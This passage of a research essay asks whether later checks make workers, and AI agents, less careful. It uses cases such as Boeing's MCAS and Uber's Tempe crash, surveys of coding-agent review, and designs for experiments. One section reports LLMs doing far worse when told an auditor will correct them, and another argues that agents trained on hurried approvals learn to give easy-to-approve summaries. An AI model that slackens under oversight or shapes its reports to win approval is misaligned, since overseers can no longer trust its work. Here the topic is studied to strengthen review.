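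But Boeing gave that account after the crashes, and the minutes of the 2016 meeting record a different reason. Attendees concluded that other systems would also react to the fault and that the effect of MCAS was small in comparison. If they believed that, they might have kept the design regardless of what they expected pilots to do.

Every airliner has pilots, so Boeing's 737 MAX cannot be compared with a pilotless version. The closest comparison is the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker, also made by Boeing. Its version of MCAS uses two sensors. The tanker has pilots too, so their presence alone does not explain why Boeing settled for one sensor on the MAX. Military requirements may explain the difference.

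Boeing also had strong reasons to save effort that were unrelated to trust in pilots. It was competing with a new Airbus model. In 2012, to lower costs, it cut 2,000 hours from the planned retesting of the MAX's electronics. In 2013 it decided to present MCAS as part of an existing system, because calling it a new function would have raised costs and could have led to more demanding certification and training. A company under that pressure might have tested less even if it had thought pilots would respond slowly.

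In trying to avoid extra training, Boeing also weakened the human check. It did not tell MAX pilots about MCAS, so most did not know the system existed. Like Uber, Boeing depended on a person to correct the machine and made that person's job harder. If either company had deliberately shifted effort from the machine to the person, we would expect it to have prepared the person better. Their actions look more like a general attempt to save time and money.

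### Rules that ask less when a person is present

Boeing did not obviously break the rules by using pilots to justify a lower hazard rating. FAA guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond appropriately to a failure. The NTSB notes that this depended partly on showing that the aircraft's controls and warnings minimized crew errors, but the FAA gave manufacturers no clear direction on how to allow for several alarms at once. By contrast, the EUROCONTROL policy described earlier forbade planners from counting safety nets towards their target. The FAA's approach gives a more complete estimate of risk if manufacturers estimate pilots' performance accurately, but if the estimate is too optimistic, a weaker aircraft can meet the rules.

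Arizona also required less of companies that kept a person in the car. Under an order that the governor signed 17 days before the Tempe crash, a company testing cars with nobody inside had to declare in writing that the cars met federal safety standards or had an exemption, and that they could reach a reasonably safe state if the driving system failed. A company with an operator in the car did not have to declare anything, so Uber did not. The difference probably had little effect on safety, because the NTSB found that the state had no process for checking whether the declarations were accurate.

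Laws on automated decisions can create a similar incentive. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when a person consents. The housing agency could avoid the article's restrictions by having a caseworker make each decision.

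A decision may still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR if a caseworker approves whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025.

Article 6(3) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts some systems in sensitive fields from the duties for high-risk AI. To qualify, a system must not profile people or pose a significant risk of harm, and it must fit one of four descriptions. One covers software that looks for patterns in decisions people have already made, provided it is not meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review. This provision rewards developers for giving the software a minor role, which may be a justified division of work, but it would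 be of little use to the housing agency, whose software recommends a result before anyone has decided.

A 2016 US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently and not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance, which the agency revised in January 2026, did not extend the exemption to software for urgent decisions, partly because a professional may not have time for this review. Boeing's assumption about pilots would not have met a similar requirement that the person have enough time to review.

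A rule that requires less testing when a person reviews the software's output can do harm if the review is weak. Suppose a regulator requires 100 days of testing for software that decides alone, but only 40 days if a caseworker reviews its recommendations. The developer saves 60 days by adding a caseworker, whether that person catches 60% of errors or 10%. At the lower catch rate, even a small rise in errors from the lighter testing would cancel the benefit of the review.

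Developers who have an incentive to test less may not act on it. The best evidence would compare the accuracy targets or testing plans that developers choose for the same system with and without a human reviewer. The Uber and Boeing investigators could not make that comparison. They also studied only systems that had failed, so they would not have seen a weak system whose operators prevented a crash.

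### Who takes the blame?

Green argues that requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed algorithms. He adds that it shifts responsibility for the harm from the agencies and companies that choose an algorithm to the front-line staff who use it. The requirement protects the institution but not the public if people cannot reliably correct the algorithm.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and the company behind it.

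The 737 MAX pilots fit this description well. They had to correct software that Boeing had not told them about, and some people blamed the crashes on their inexperience. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure disputed this, pointing out that the captain of the first aircraft had flown 737s for more than 5,100 hours. The operator in Tempe fits less well, because watching a television show clearly broke the rules and an attentive person could probably have prevented the crash. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause but also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed.

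Shifting blame could make developers less careful, just as it could make the first-line reviewer less careful. In the exponential effort model, if a reviewer catches 60% of errors and takes half the blame for the rest, the developer's best choice is to make no effort. Then 8% of decisions are still wrong after review, twice as many as with no reviewer. Real developers also have reasons other than avoiding blame to do good work.

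Participants in this debate can also overlook the people affected by decisions. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) observes that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses a system. Ji considers it more important to ask whether the person subject to the decision can still understand and question it. An applicant wrongly refused a benefit gains little from knowing that a caseworker was formally in charge.

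The main reply to Green is that some systems cannot yet be made reliable and would be more dangerous without a person. The Tempe investigation supports this. The NTSB expected an experimental system to fail and wanted several layers of protection against those failures. It did not conclude that Uber should remove the operators. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. The investigators welcomed both changes.

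This reply is strongest when people have to use an unreliable system, or when its developers can improve it only by testing it in the real world. It is weaker when an organisation could wait. The housing agency can let caseworkers decide applications by hand until the software is good enough, so having a reviewer is a poor reason to introduce it early.

Green would allow human review, but only after agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that people can oversee it effectively. Before anyone died, Uber had caught operators using their phones, and one of Boeing's own pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond. A regulator that had asked for this evidence could have challenged both companies' assumptions about operators and pilots, whether or not developers had taken less care because a person would check.

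## Are people less careful with AI output when a reviewer will follow?

Uber and Boeing built automated systems and relied on other people to correct them. Many people now use an AI system that somebody else built, look over its output and pass it to a colleague for review. They may check less carefully because the AI is often right, or because the colleague will look again. Recent surveys and code records suggest that many of them check loosely. But these studies do not compare people who expect a colleague's review with people who don't, so they cannot show how much of the loose checking comes from expecting a review.

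### How AI-written code reaches a reviewer

A developer describes a task to a *coding agent*, an AI system that plans the work, edits files and runs commands. The agent may ask permission before taking some of these actions. When it finishes, the developer can read, test and correct the code before submitting it as a pull request. Automated tests often run at this point, and a second developer may ask for changes before approving the code. The first developer is therefore both a reviewer of the agent's work and someone who submits work for review.

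Suppose a team's developers submit five faults per 100 changes when they write the code themselves and eight when an agent writes it, and a reviewer checks the code in both cases. The three extra faults could come from the agent's mistakes or from developers trusting the agent too much. To find out whether developers also rely on the reviewer, the team would need to know how many faults they leave in agent-written code when no reviewer will follow. If that number were six, expecting a reviewer would account for two of the eight faults.

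### Do developers check the code before they submit it?

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Asked how they reviewed it, 56% said they inspected diffs (which show what changed), 38% said they relied on automated tests and 21% on another developer. More than two thirds agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents write.

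Some of the 21% who relied on another developer may skip reading the AI output because a colleague will do it, while others may read it carefully and then ask a colleague as well. The survey does not separate these groups or compare how carefully the same people work when no colleague will review their work.

In public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, a second person often doesn't review AI-written code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The equivalent figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. If these developers knew that nobody else would look, the expectation of a later review cannot explain any carelessness on their part, though trust in the AI could.

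Review then became more common. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written code, about 14%. If expecting a review makes developers careless, the code they submitted in 2026 should have been worse than it would have been if review had not become more common. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure faults in code when it was submitted, and better agents could have hidden such a decline anyway.

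They also warn that their results depend on how they count reviewers. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if the developer who invoked the agent counts as a reviewer, but less if that developer counts as an author checking their own work. The trend towards more review contrasts with *Habituation at the Gate*, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both could be true if more pull requests get a review but each review is less thorough.

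### Is worse code reaching reviewers?

Some reviewers think submitters leave too much work to them. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and used the term "reviewability debt" for the work a reviewer must do when nobody has explained the code, tested it properly or taken responsibility for it. Respondents did not reject AI-written code outright, but they were more willing to review it if the change was limited in scope and the submitter had tested it, had answered questions about it and would maintain it later.

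People who are less careful because a reviewer will follow would produce this kind of debt, but someone who trusted the AI completely, or a newcomer who had never learned to test code, would submit much the same pull request. The complaints in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of developers' posts on Reddit and Hacker News, point more towards trust in the AI. Many developers endorsed the norm "It's not AI's code, it's my code", and one organisation barred submitters from ever shifting responsibility to AI. Neither the norm nor the rule mentions shifting responsibility to the reviewer.

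Reviewers' attitudes could also make submitters more careful. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which also draws on 239 practitioners, respondents said they were more likely to withhold approval from AI-written code than from human-written code when they were still uncertain. A developer who expects this has a reason to test the code before submitting it. The survey relies on reviewers' own accounts and does not cover how submitters respond.

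Measures of code quality do not show a general decline. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) covers 37,623 pull requests from five coding agents, along with comparable human work, from December 2024 to July 2025. Projects later reverted 6.1% of the pull requests written by OpenAI's Codex, about half the rate for human ones. Code from the five agents combined also had 37% lower odds than human code of containing a "security smell", a pattern that may indicate a weakness, such as a password written into the code.

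Revert rates are a poor measure of how careful submitters are, because reverts happen after review. A low rate could mean that the code was good when submitted or that reviewers caught most of the faults. The security measure is based on the code itself, but it covers only certain weaknesses, and a more capable agent could improve the result even if the developer checked less.

Review load is similarly ambiguous evidence. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that submitters left more faults or that reviewers checked more closely.

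Ferdous (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, analysed 3,109 pull requests and found that developers abandoned more of those with comments only from AI reviewers than of those with comments only from people. This does not isolate the effect of expecting a review either, because both groups were reviewed and abandoned code was not necessarily written carelessly. A better comparison would take similar agent-written changes, tell only some developers in advance that a colleague must approve them, and count the faults at submission.

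Approval records can mislead researchers about whether a person reviewed a change. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where coding agents acted through employees' accounts, so an employee's name on an approval does not establish that a person read the code.

### Reading scans with AI

In medical imaging, an AI system may mark a scan before one or two radiologists read it. Like the submitting developer, the first radiologist can rely on the AI and may also expect a colleague to check the result. In the breast-screening study, radiologists overturned wrong opinions more readily when they came from AI than when they came from a colleague. But the study tested only the later reader, so it does not show whether the first radiologist reads less carefully because another will follow.

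A trial that randomises only the AI cannot show whether people are less careful when a reviewer will follow, however large it is. If a second radiologist follows in both groups, the trial measures only the effect of the AI. If the AI replaces the second radiologist in one group, two things change at once. Suppose first readers find 80 of 100 cancers when a colleague will follow, and 84 when they have the AI's marks but no colleague. The AI may have helped them find four more, or they may have looked harder because theirs was the last human reading.

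Many trials also don't measure how trust changes over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes with continued use. Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring a *habituation effect*, the difference between people who have had the algorithm's help all along and people getting it for the first time. Researchers could make the same comparison between radiologists used to double reading and those new to it.

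The nurses' simulation is the closest measurement from health care because it compared first checkers with people checking alone. It involved no AI, and the nurses were looking for medication errors, so its result may not apply to radiologists.

### Approving what an agent does

A coding agent can do harm before it finishes any code, for example by deleting data or exposing a password. Wu and colleagues asked developers about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be chance.

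A developer might approve actions quickly because somebody will review the code later, but that reviewer cannot stop a command that has already run and may see no trace of it in the code. The survey offers little sign that developers rely on later review in this way. Wu and colleagues found links between particular review habits and hasty approvals, but none involved relying on another developer. Only about 43 people relied on one, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

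Developers who inspect diffs reported less hasty approval for four of the riskier types of action, although they might be expected to approve actions more freely because they will read the code later. They may be more careful people. By contrast, Wu and colleagues report, from records of millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have replaced approval in advance with watching and stepping in, which could be a sensible way to divide their effort, at least for actions they can undo.

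The survey also provides weak evidence against overcompensation. Half of the developers required extra human review for high-risk changes, and about half restricted what the agent could access. If such safeguards had made developers feel safe enough to hand over more, those who used them should have given their agents more autonomy. Wu and colleagues tested 110 links between safeguards and autonomy, and none was significant. The evidence is weak because all the answers are self-reports from one moment and testing so many links at once makes a small effect hard to detect. A study that followed the same developers before and after their employer added a second approver would be more informative.

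### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than a person can follow, so the overseer starts approving requests out of habit. The overseer also does less of the underlying work, loses practice at it and knows less about the current state of the task. This leaves them badly prepared to notice the agent's rare, serious mistakes.

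They add that poor oversight could make the agent worse. If a company trains an agent on users' approvals, a tired user's quick approval counts as a success, so the agent may learn to produce confident, simplified summaries that are easy to approve. Careless review would then degrade the agent's work through training, without the agent anticipating the review.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that better explanations would solve the problem, arguing that tired people rarely read explanations closely and may trust the agent more because it offers them.

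Their paper reviews other research and reports no new experiment. Habitual approval is plausible and fits what developers report about themselves. The claim about lasting loss of skill needs a test that compares people who have used an algorithm, now working without it, with people who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi call a difference of this kind a *skilling effect*. Neither process requires a later reviewer, because a person who oversees an agent alone could tire and lose skill just as fast.

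Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies including planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them, having people regularly do the work without AI, and having a second person review consequential actions. They do not discuss whether the first person would then look less closely. An organisation that added a second person could test this by planting the same errors before and after that person started, and comparing how many the first person caught.

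### Do AI systems relax when told that a checker follows?

AI systems make this question easier to test, because a researcher can give one the same task twice and change only what it is told will happen next. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, came close to doing this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model was first shown a wrong answer, then had to find an identifier by linking three facts scattered among irrelevant log entries. The researchers placed the task inside material from three sets of test questions, which gave nine combinations of model and background material. In some trials, they told the model that a named AI auditor would evaluate its output and correct any errors.

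With one auditor announced, accuracy fell by no more than four percentage points in five of the nine combinations, and none of these declines was statistically significant. Accuracy stayed at 100% in three others. In the remaining combination, where the background was a set of conversations, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25%.

That collapse is the most direct evidence that an AI system can do worse when it expects a checker, but relaxation may not be the cause. GPT-5.4 adopted the wrong answer in only 7% of those trials and mostly ignored it. It may have left the problem to the auditor, or the extra text may have confused it about which task to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got only 52% right with the same background conversations and no auditor, which suggests that the conversations were distracting. GPT-5.4's written reasoning doesn't show which explanation is right, since the model had written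 down almost none even when it was nearly always correct.

Accuracy fell much more widely when Shehata and Li told the model that there were two or more auditors, but they also told it that the auditors had all agreed on the wrong answer. Those results show models conforming to a stated opinion, so they are not evidence that models take less care because somebody will correct them.

Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested the effect of shared responsibility. AI agents handled six steps of a simulated supply chain, and Arslan told each agent either that it was individually responsible for flagging problems or that the responsibility was shared. Contrary to the prediction, the harm from sharing responsibility did not grow as more companies took part. In an unplanned analysis, agents with individual responsibility were about four to six percentage points better at telling faulty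 cases from clean ones. For one of the two models, this advantage depended on the most emphatic wording. In both conditions, the first five agents had other agents after them in the chain, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of expecting a check.

It does show a later reviewer relying on earlier work. In one set of chains, when no agent had named the true source of a fault, an AI auditor found it only 4.1% of the time from the agents' reports, compared with 60.3% from the original documents. Deleting the agents' guesses about the source from the reports raised the figure to 45.2%. When the guesses were right, deleting them made the auditor less accurate.

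AI teams can also lose efficiency for reasons other than reduced effort. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that each added agent contributes less as a team grows, largely because the agents' answers overlap. The paper treats the resemblance to human groups as structural and does not claim that the agents make less effort.

A cleaner test would give an agent a real task on which its effort can vary, such as writing a program that it can test any number of times. In half the runs, the instructions would include a sentence telling the agent that a competent reviewer will correct any mistakes, and in the rest they would include an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Researchers could then compare how many tests the agent runs and how many faults remain in the code it hands over.

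## How could a study detect relaxation caused by a later check?

A study needs to measure how much knowing about a later check changes upstream errors. Workers have relaxed if their error rate at handover is higher when they know that a check will follow (u₁) than when they do the same kind of work and expect no check (u₀). A researcher can test an AI agent by giving it the same task twice and changing only the sentence that tells it whether a check will follow. People remember their first attempt, so a study of people has to compare different groups, or the same people on different work.

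### Why ordinary records mislead

Suppose the housing agency learns of its mistakes only through complaints, and one wrong decision in 20 leads to a complaint. If it makes 40 wrong decisions a month, it records two. The agency adds a second reviewer, who catches 24 of the 40. Recorded errors rise at least twelvefold, although the upstream work is as good as before.

Organisations also tend to add checks where work is already poor. If the agency puts second reviewers in its worst offices, those offices will probably still make more upstream errors than the others, and review will seem to have made people careless. A before-and-after comparison can mislead in the opposite direction. An office that gets its reviewer after an unusually bad month would probably have improved anyway, and that improvement could hide relaxation.

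Other changes often happen at the same time, as they did at Yahoo, such as new software, new trainees or harder cases. Reported errors may also be too few to compare. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* points out that the hospital that recorded five errors under double-checking and four under single-checking did not report whether its study was large enough to detect a real difference.

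### Telling some people that a review will follow

The most direct approach is to tell randomly chosen workers that a colleague will review their work, tell the rest that nobody will, and count errors at handover. Cymek did this, while Bertović had the same people work under both beliefs. Workers have to believe what they are told, so Cymek had partners log in together and flashed an icon when files were supposedly passing between their computers, which were not connected.

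In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) randomly varied whether an AI or a human would evaluate people's work in an online job. People with an AI evaluator produced more, but their work was of lower quality after adjusting for quantity. Because everyone expected some evaluation, the experiment does not measure relaxation caused by a later check. Its results still show why researchers should record output as well as error rates. If workers who expect a review finish 20% more files at the same error rate, they also pass on 20% more errors.

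Expecting a review and receiving one can have separate effects. Placebo researchers face a similar problem and use a *balanced placebo design*, in which half the participants get a drug, half get a placebo, and researchers lie to half of each group about which they got. At the housing agency, researchers would tell half of the first-line reviewers to expect a second review, then review the work of half of each group. Suppose that expecting a review raises the upstream error rate from 4% to 5%, while advice based on the second reviewer's findings lowers it by one point. Among reviewers told the truth, the rate would be 4% with or without a second review, so comparing only them would hide the relaxation. Among those told a lie, the rate would be 5% for reviewers who expected a review but didn't get one, and 3% for those who got one without expecting it.

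However, participants can discover the lie through experience. In *The balanced placebo design*, Lyvers and Maltzman gave 80 people either vodka and tonic or plain tonic. When people expected plain tonic but got vodka, the effects of the alcohol overrode what the researchers had told them. Similarly, a first-line reviewer told there would be no later check would stop believing it once corrected files came back, so any advice would have to look like ordinary training. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* describes a simpler design, similar to Bertović's and Cymek's experiments, in which everyone gets the placebo and only the information varies. This design can show the effect of expecting a review, but not the effect of having seen how good the reviewer is.

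Researchers can avoid lying by announcing a true chance of review, such as 0, 10, 50 or 100%. The effort model predicts very different responses depending on whether errors go back to their author. These figures use the agency's earlier numbers, with a reviewer who catches 60% of errors in the files they read:

| Announced chance of review | Upstream error rate if no errors go back | Upstream error rate if 80% of caught errors go back |
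|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.7% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 10% | 2.2% |

Most of the predicted relaxation occurs between review rates of 50% and 100%, so a study that compared only 0% and 10% would probably miss it. In the 50% group, workers cannot tell which files the second reviewer will read, so reviewed and unreviewed files should contain about the same share of errors at handover. Any difference after review is therefore due to the reviewer.

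The best field model is Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), a study of 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads. Randomly selected villages learned before construction that government auditors would certainly examine their project, while the others faced the usual chance of about 4%. Olken's engineers later dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what each road had cost, and compared this with the village's reported spending. On average about 24% of the money was missing, and the certainty of an audit reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points.

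The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villagers did not hear about the survey until the surveyors arrived. A study of review should copy both features. But the auditors mainly threatened to expose wrongdoing at a public meeting and did not promise to repair the road, so the result is evidence about accountability, not about relying on someone to fix mistakes.

### Separating relaxation from accountability

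A simple comparison of u₁ and u₀ mixes the effect of having mistakes corrected with the effect of having them exposed. Researchers can separate the two by randomly assigning workers to four groups:

| | Nobody traces errors | Errors go back to their author |
|---|---|---|
| No correction before release | Starting point for comparison | Effect of accountability alone |
| Correction before release | Effect of the safety net alone | Both effects together |

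Relaxation should be easiest to detect when someone corrects workers' errors without tracing them back to the workers who made them. The workers have to believe that nobody will trace their errors, so the agency must promise this and keep its promise.

Checking may do little for quality if mistakes have no serious consequences. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports a field experiment in which students were hired to identify euro coins. Monitoring improved their work only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but it made them much less punctual whatever the penalties. A study that measured only errors would have missed the drop in punctuality.

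### Introducing or withdrawing a real check

An agency that plans to hire second reviewers can introduce them one office at a time, in random order. During the rollout, some offices have a reviewer and others do not yet, so a software update that affects every office equally will not distort the comparison. Researchers call this a *stepped-wedge* trial.

Wang and Baiocchi propose an extended version for testing algorithms that assist people. One group starts using the algorithm at staggered times, another stops at staggered times, a third always uses it, and a fourth never does. The same design could show whether the effect of review changes with experience. Suppose an office gets 4% of decisions wrong without a second reviewer, 3.5% in its first week with one, and 5% a year later. Researchers who stopped after a week would conclude that review makes people more careful. If the error rate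 stayed at 4.5% after the reviewer left, while offices that had never had one remained at 4%, some of the harm would have persisted after review ended.

This design assumes that people do not respond to a change before it happens. Staff who hear in March that a reviewer will arrive in June may already behave differently in May, so the agency should announce the change shortly before it takes effect.

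Researchers should also assign each person or office to a single condition, rather than assigning individual files. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss a Wisconsin trial in which one judge saw a defendant's risk score only in even-numbered cases. They argue that a judge who wants to be consistent might ignore the scores, or apply patterns learned from them to the other cases. Similarly, a first-line reviewer who knows that only even-numbered files get a second review might work at the same pace on every file, which would hide relaxation. Or the reviewer might put less effort into those files and more into the others, which would exaggerate it. Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts for a related reason, since officials in one village might expect auditors visiting a neighbouring village to visit them too.

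Where a check already exists, researchers can withdraw it from one unit at a time, in random order. *Impact of disinvestment from weekend allied health services* reports trials that used this method for a different kind of service. Two Australian hospitals removed existing weekend services, such as physiotherapy, from one ward each month. *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* describes a similar plan for alarms that warn staff when a patient gets up. Researchers looking for relaxation would also need to count errors in the upstream work at handover, because patients' outcomes depend on both that work and the loss of the service. People who have worked with a check for years may have become less skilled as well as less careful, so their first weeks without it may not show how they would have worked if it had never existed.

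### Planted errors and measures of effort

Researchers can plant errors so that they know exactly how many there are, since auditors who search for real errors will miss some. Airports have long done this with *threat image projection*, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. The system records whether the screener notices, then immediately reveals that the threat was not real.

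In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. When the images were hard enough, about 100 per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. A study that compares two large groups needs fewer images per person, because chance variation in individual scores averages out.

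Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the planted images was also associated with nearly 50% higher odds of catching people carrying real prohibited items in covert tests. But screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items. Some planted images look artificial, and screeners may come to recognise those they have seen before. As average scores rose to about 90%, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 increased from 93 to 189. The airport's data also had no usable record of false alarms.

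The housing agency could plant wrong recommendations in the software's output and compare how many the first-line reviewer misses when a second reviewer will check the work and when no one will. This would measure how well reviewers catch the software's mistakes, but not how many mistakes they make themselves. Reviewers who know about the tests may also be more alert than usual, which would make any relaxation look smaller.

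Measures of effort can show a change before error counts do. Cymek measured inspection time and area searched, and a software team could count the tests a developer runs and the changed files they open. A study also needs error counts, because someone who spends less time may have become more efficient, and unnoticed lapses may not affect the effort measures.

### Misleading staff and removing safeguards

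The American Psychological Association allows deception in research if the study is valuable enough, honest alternatives are not feasible, and researchers explain the deception afterwards. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) argue in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* that this is not enough, because people never get to decide whether to join a study that will deceive them. They recommend *authorised deception*, which means telling people beforehand that the researchers have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* adds that explaining a deception afterwards does not let people consent to it retrospectively. A US research rule published by the Social Security Administration exempts certain harmless behavioural experiments from its usual requirements, but those involving deception qualify only if participants agreed in advance to be misled.

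Warning participants about deception could spoil the experiment by making them suspicious. Miller and colleagues describe a study in which students falsely expected electric shocks. Those who had been told that a few psychology experiments use deception were just as anxious as the rest. But that warning was much vaguer than the one given in authorised deception. In a study of review, anyone who suspects that the promised reviewer does not exist has a reason to take more care, which would hide any relaxation.

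Deception in a workplace study can also harm people outside the study. If researchers falsely promise a second review of real benefit applications, staff may become less careful, and no reviewer will catch their errors. Falsely denying that a review will follow is safer for applicants, but it misleads employees who may not feel free to refuse to take part. It is therefore best to use false announcements only with practice files and to tell staff the truth about real work.

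Withdrawing a check openly still exposes people to risk. The hospital researchers tried to limit that risk by setting in advance how much worse results could get before they would judge the service necessary. Their protocol, *Application of a novel disinvestment research design*, also included monthly safety checks and rules for stopping early. A trial like this is easiest to defend when there is already good reason to doubt that the check works.

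### How many items would a study need?

Suppose 5% of items contain an error when workers expect no review, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6.5%. This chance is the study's *power*. With the usual 5% significance level, and error rates of p₀ and p₁ in the two groups, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

items, which comes to about 3,800.

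That would be enough if every item came from a different worker. But careful workers make fewer errors than careless ones, so 50 items from one person provide less information than 50 items from 50 people. The *intraclass correlation* measures how alike one worker's items are, from 0 if they are no more alike than items from different workers to 1 if they are all the same. If the correlation is 0.05 and each worker handles 50 items, the sample must be 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as large. Each group then needs about 13,000 items from about 260 workers.

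The size of the rise matters even more. The first and last rows below show the rises that would cancel the benefit of a reviewer who catches 10% or 60% of errors:

| Rise in upstream error rate | Items per group if independent | Items per group with 50 per worker | Workers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 5.6% | 25,400 | 87,700 | 1,750 |
| 5% to 6.5% | 3,800 | 13,000 | 260 |
| 5% to 12.5% | 220 | 755 | 15 |

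A fairly small study can therefore find out whether relaxation has cancelled the benefit of a good reviewer, but almost no single organisation could run a study large enough to find this out for a weak one.

Collecting more items from each worker helps little. Even with 200 items each, detecting a rise to 6.5% takes about 207 workers per group. Comparing workers with themselves is much more efficient. If each handles 50 items with a later review and 50 without, about 72 workers are enough in total, provided that everyone responds by a similar amount and habits from one period do not carry over into the next.

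Planted errors help too, because people miss them far more often than 5% of the time. Detecting a rise in the share missed from 30% to 39%, the same proportional increase, takes only about 430 planted errors per group, before allowing for differences between workers.

### A protocol for a team that reviews AI output

Suppose a benefits office has 40 first-line reviewers, who each check about 60 AI recommendations a day, and is considering adding second reviewers. If it runs the study before deciding, no applicant gets less protection than they have now.

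An ethics committee approves the plan, and staff can decline to take part without their managers finding out. The researchers explain that some files will be tests and that individual results will not affect anyone's pay or appraisal. They don't say which files are tests, but everything they tell staff is true.

The researchers randomly assign 20 people to an untraced group and 20 to a traced group. In the untraced group, a second reviewer corrects errors without telling anyone who made them. In the traced group, each error goes back to its author the next morning. Everyone works for four weeks with a second reviewer and four weeks without one. Half of each group starts with the second reviewer, and people learn on the first morning of each period whether they will have one.

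About 3% of files contain a planted error, such as a recommendation that ignores part of an applicant's income. These files are altered copies of old applications, and the software withdraws them before any letter goes out. The researchers discard data from the first week of each period to give people time to adjust, which leaves about 27 planted errors per person in each condition.

The main outcome, chosen in advance, is the change in the share of planted errors that the untraced group misses at handover. If this share rises from 30% to 39%, the study has a better than 80% chance of detecting the change, as long as people respond by similar amounts. The researchers also record time per file, attachments opened, files completed and correct recommendations that people wrongly changed. At the end of each period, they ask staff to estimate how many of every ten errors the second reviewer catches,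 because people who don't trust the reviewer to catch errors have little reason to relax.

Auditors later examine 50 real files per person from each period, using copies saved at handover and without knowing which condition applied. The office corrects any wrong decisions they find. This sample is too small to detect a modest change in real errors, but it could show that the results from planted errors are badly misleading. Someone outside the office sees the audit results every week and stops the study if the share of wrong decisions reaches twice its usual level.

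Eight weeks may be too short for people to learn how much they can rely on a reviewer. So the office keeps second reviewers for a randomly chosen half of each group for another six months, and continues planting errors for everyone.

If the untraced group's miss rate does not change, the margin of error will be about five or six percentage points either way. The study could miss some relaxation, but not anything close to the rise from 30% to 75% that would cancel the benefit of a reviewer who catches 60% of errors. If the miss rate rises to 39% and the reviewer catches 60% of the missed errors, 15.6% of planted errors will escape instead of the expected 12%. The office will lose a fifth of the expected gain, but should still add the second reviewer if the remaining gain is worth the cost. If the traced group did not relax, the office should also send errors back to the people who made them.
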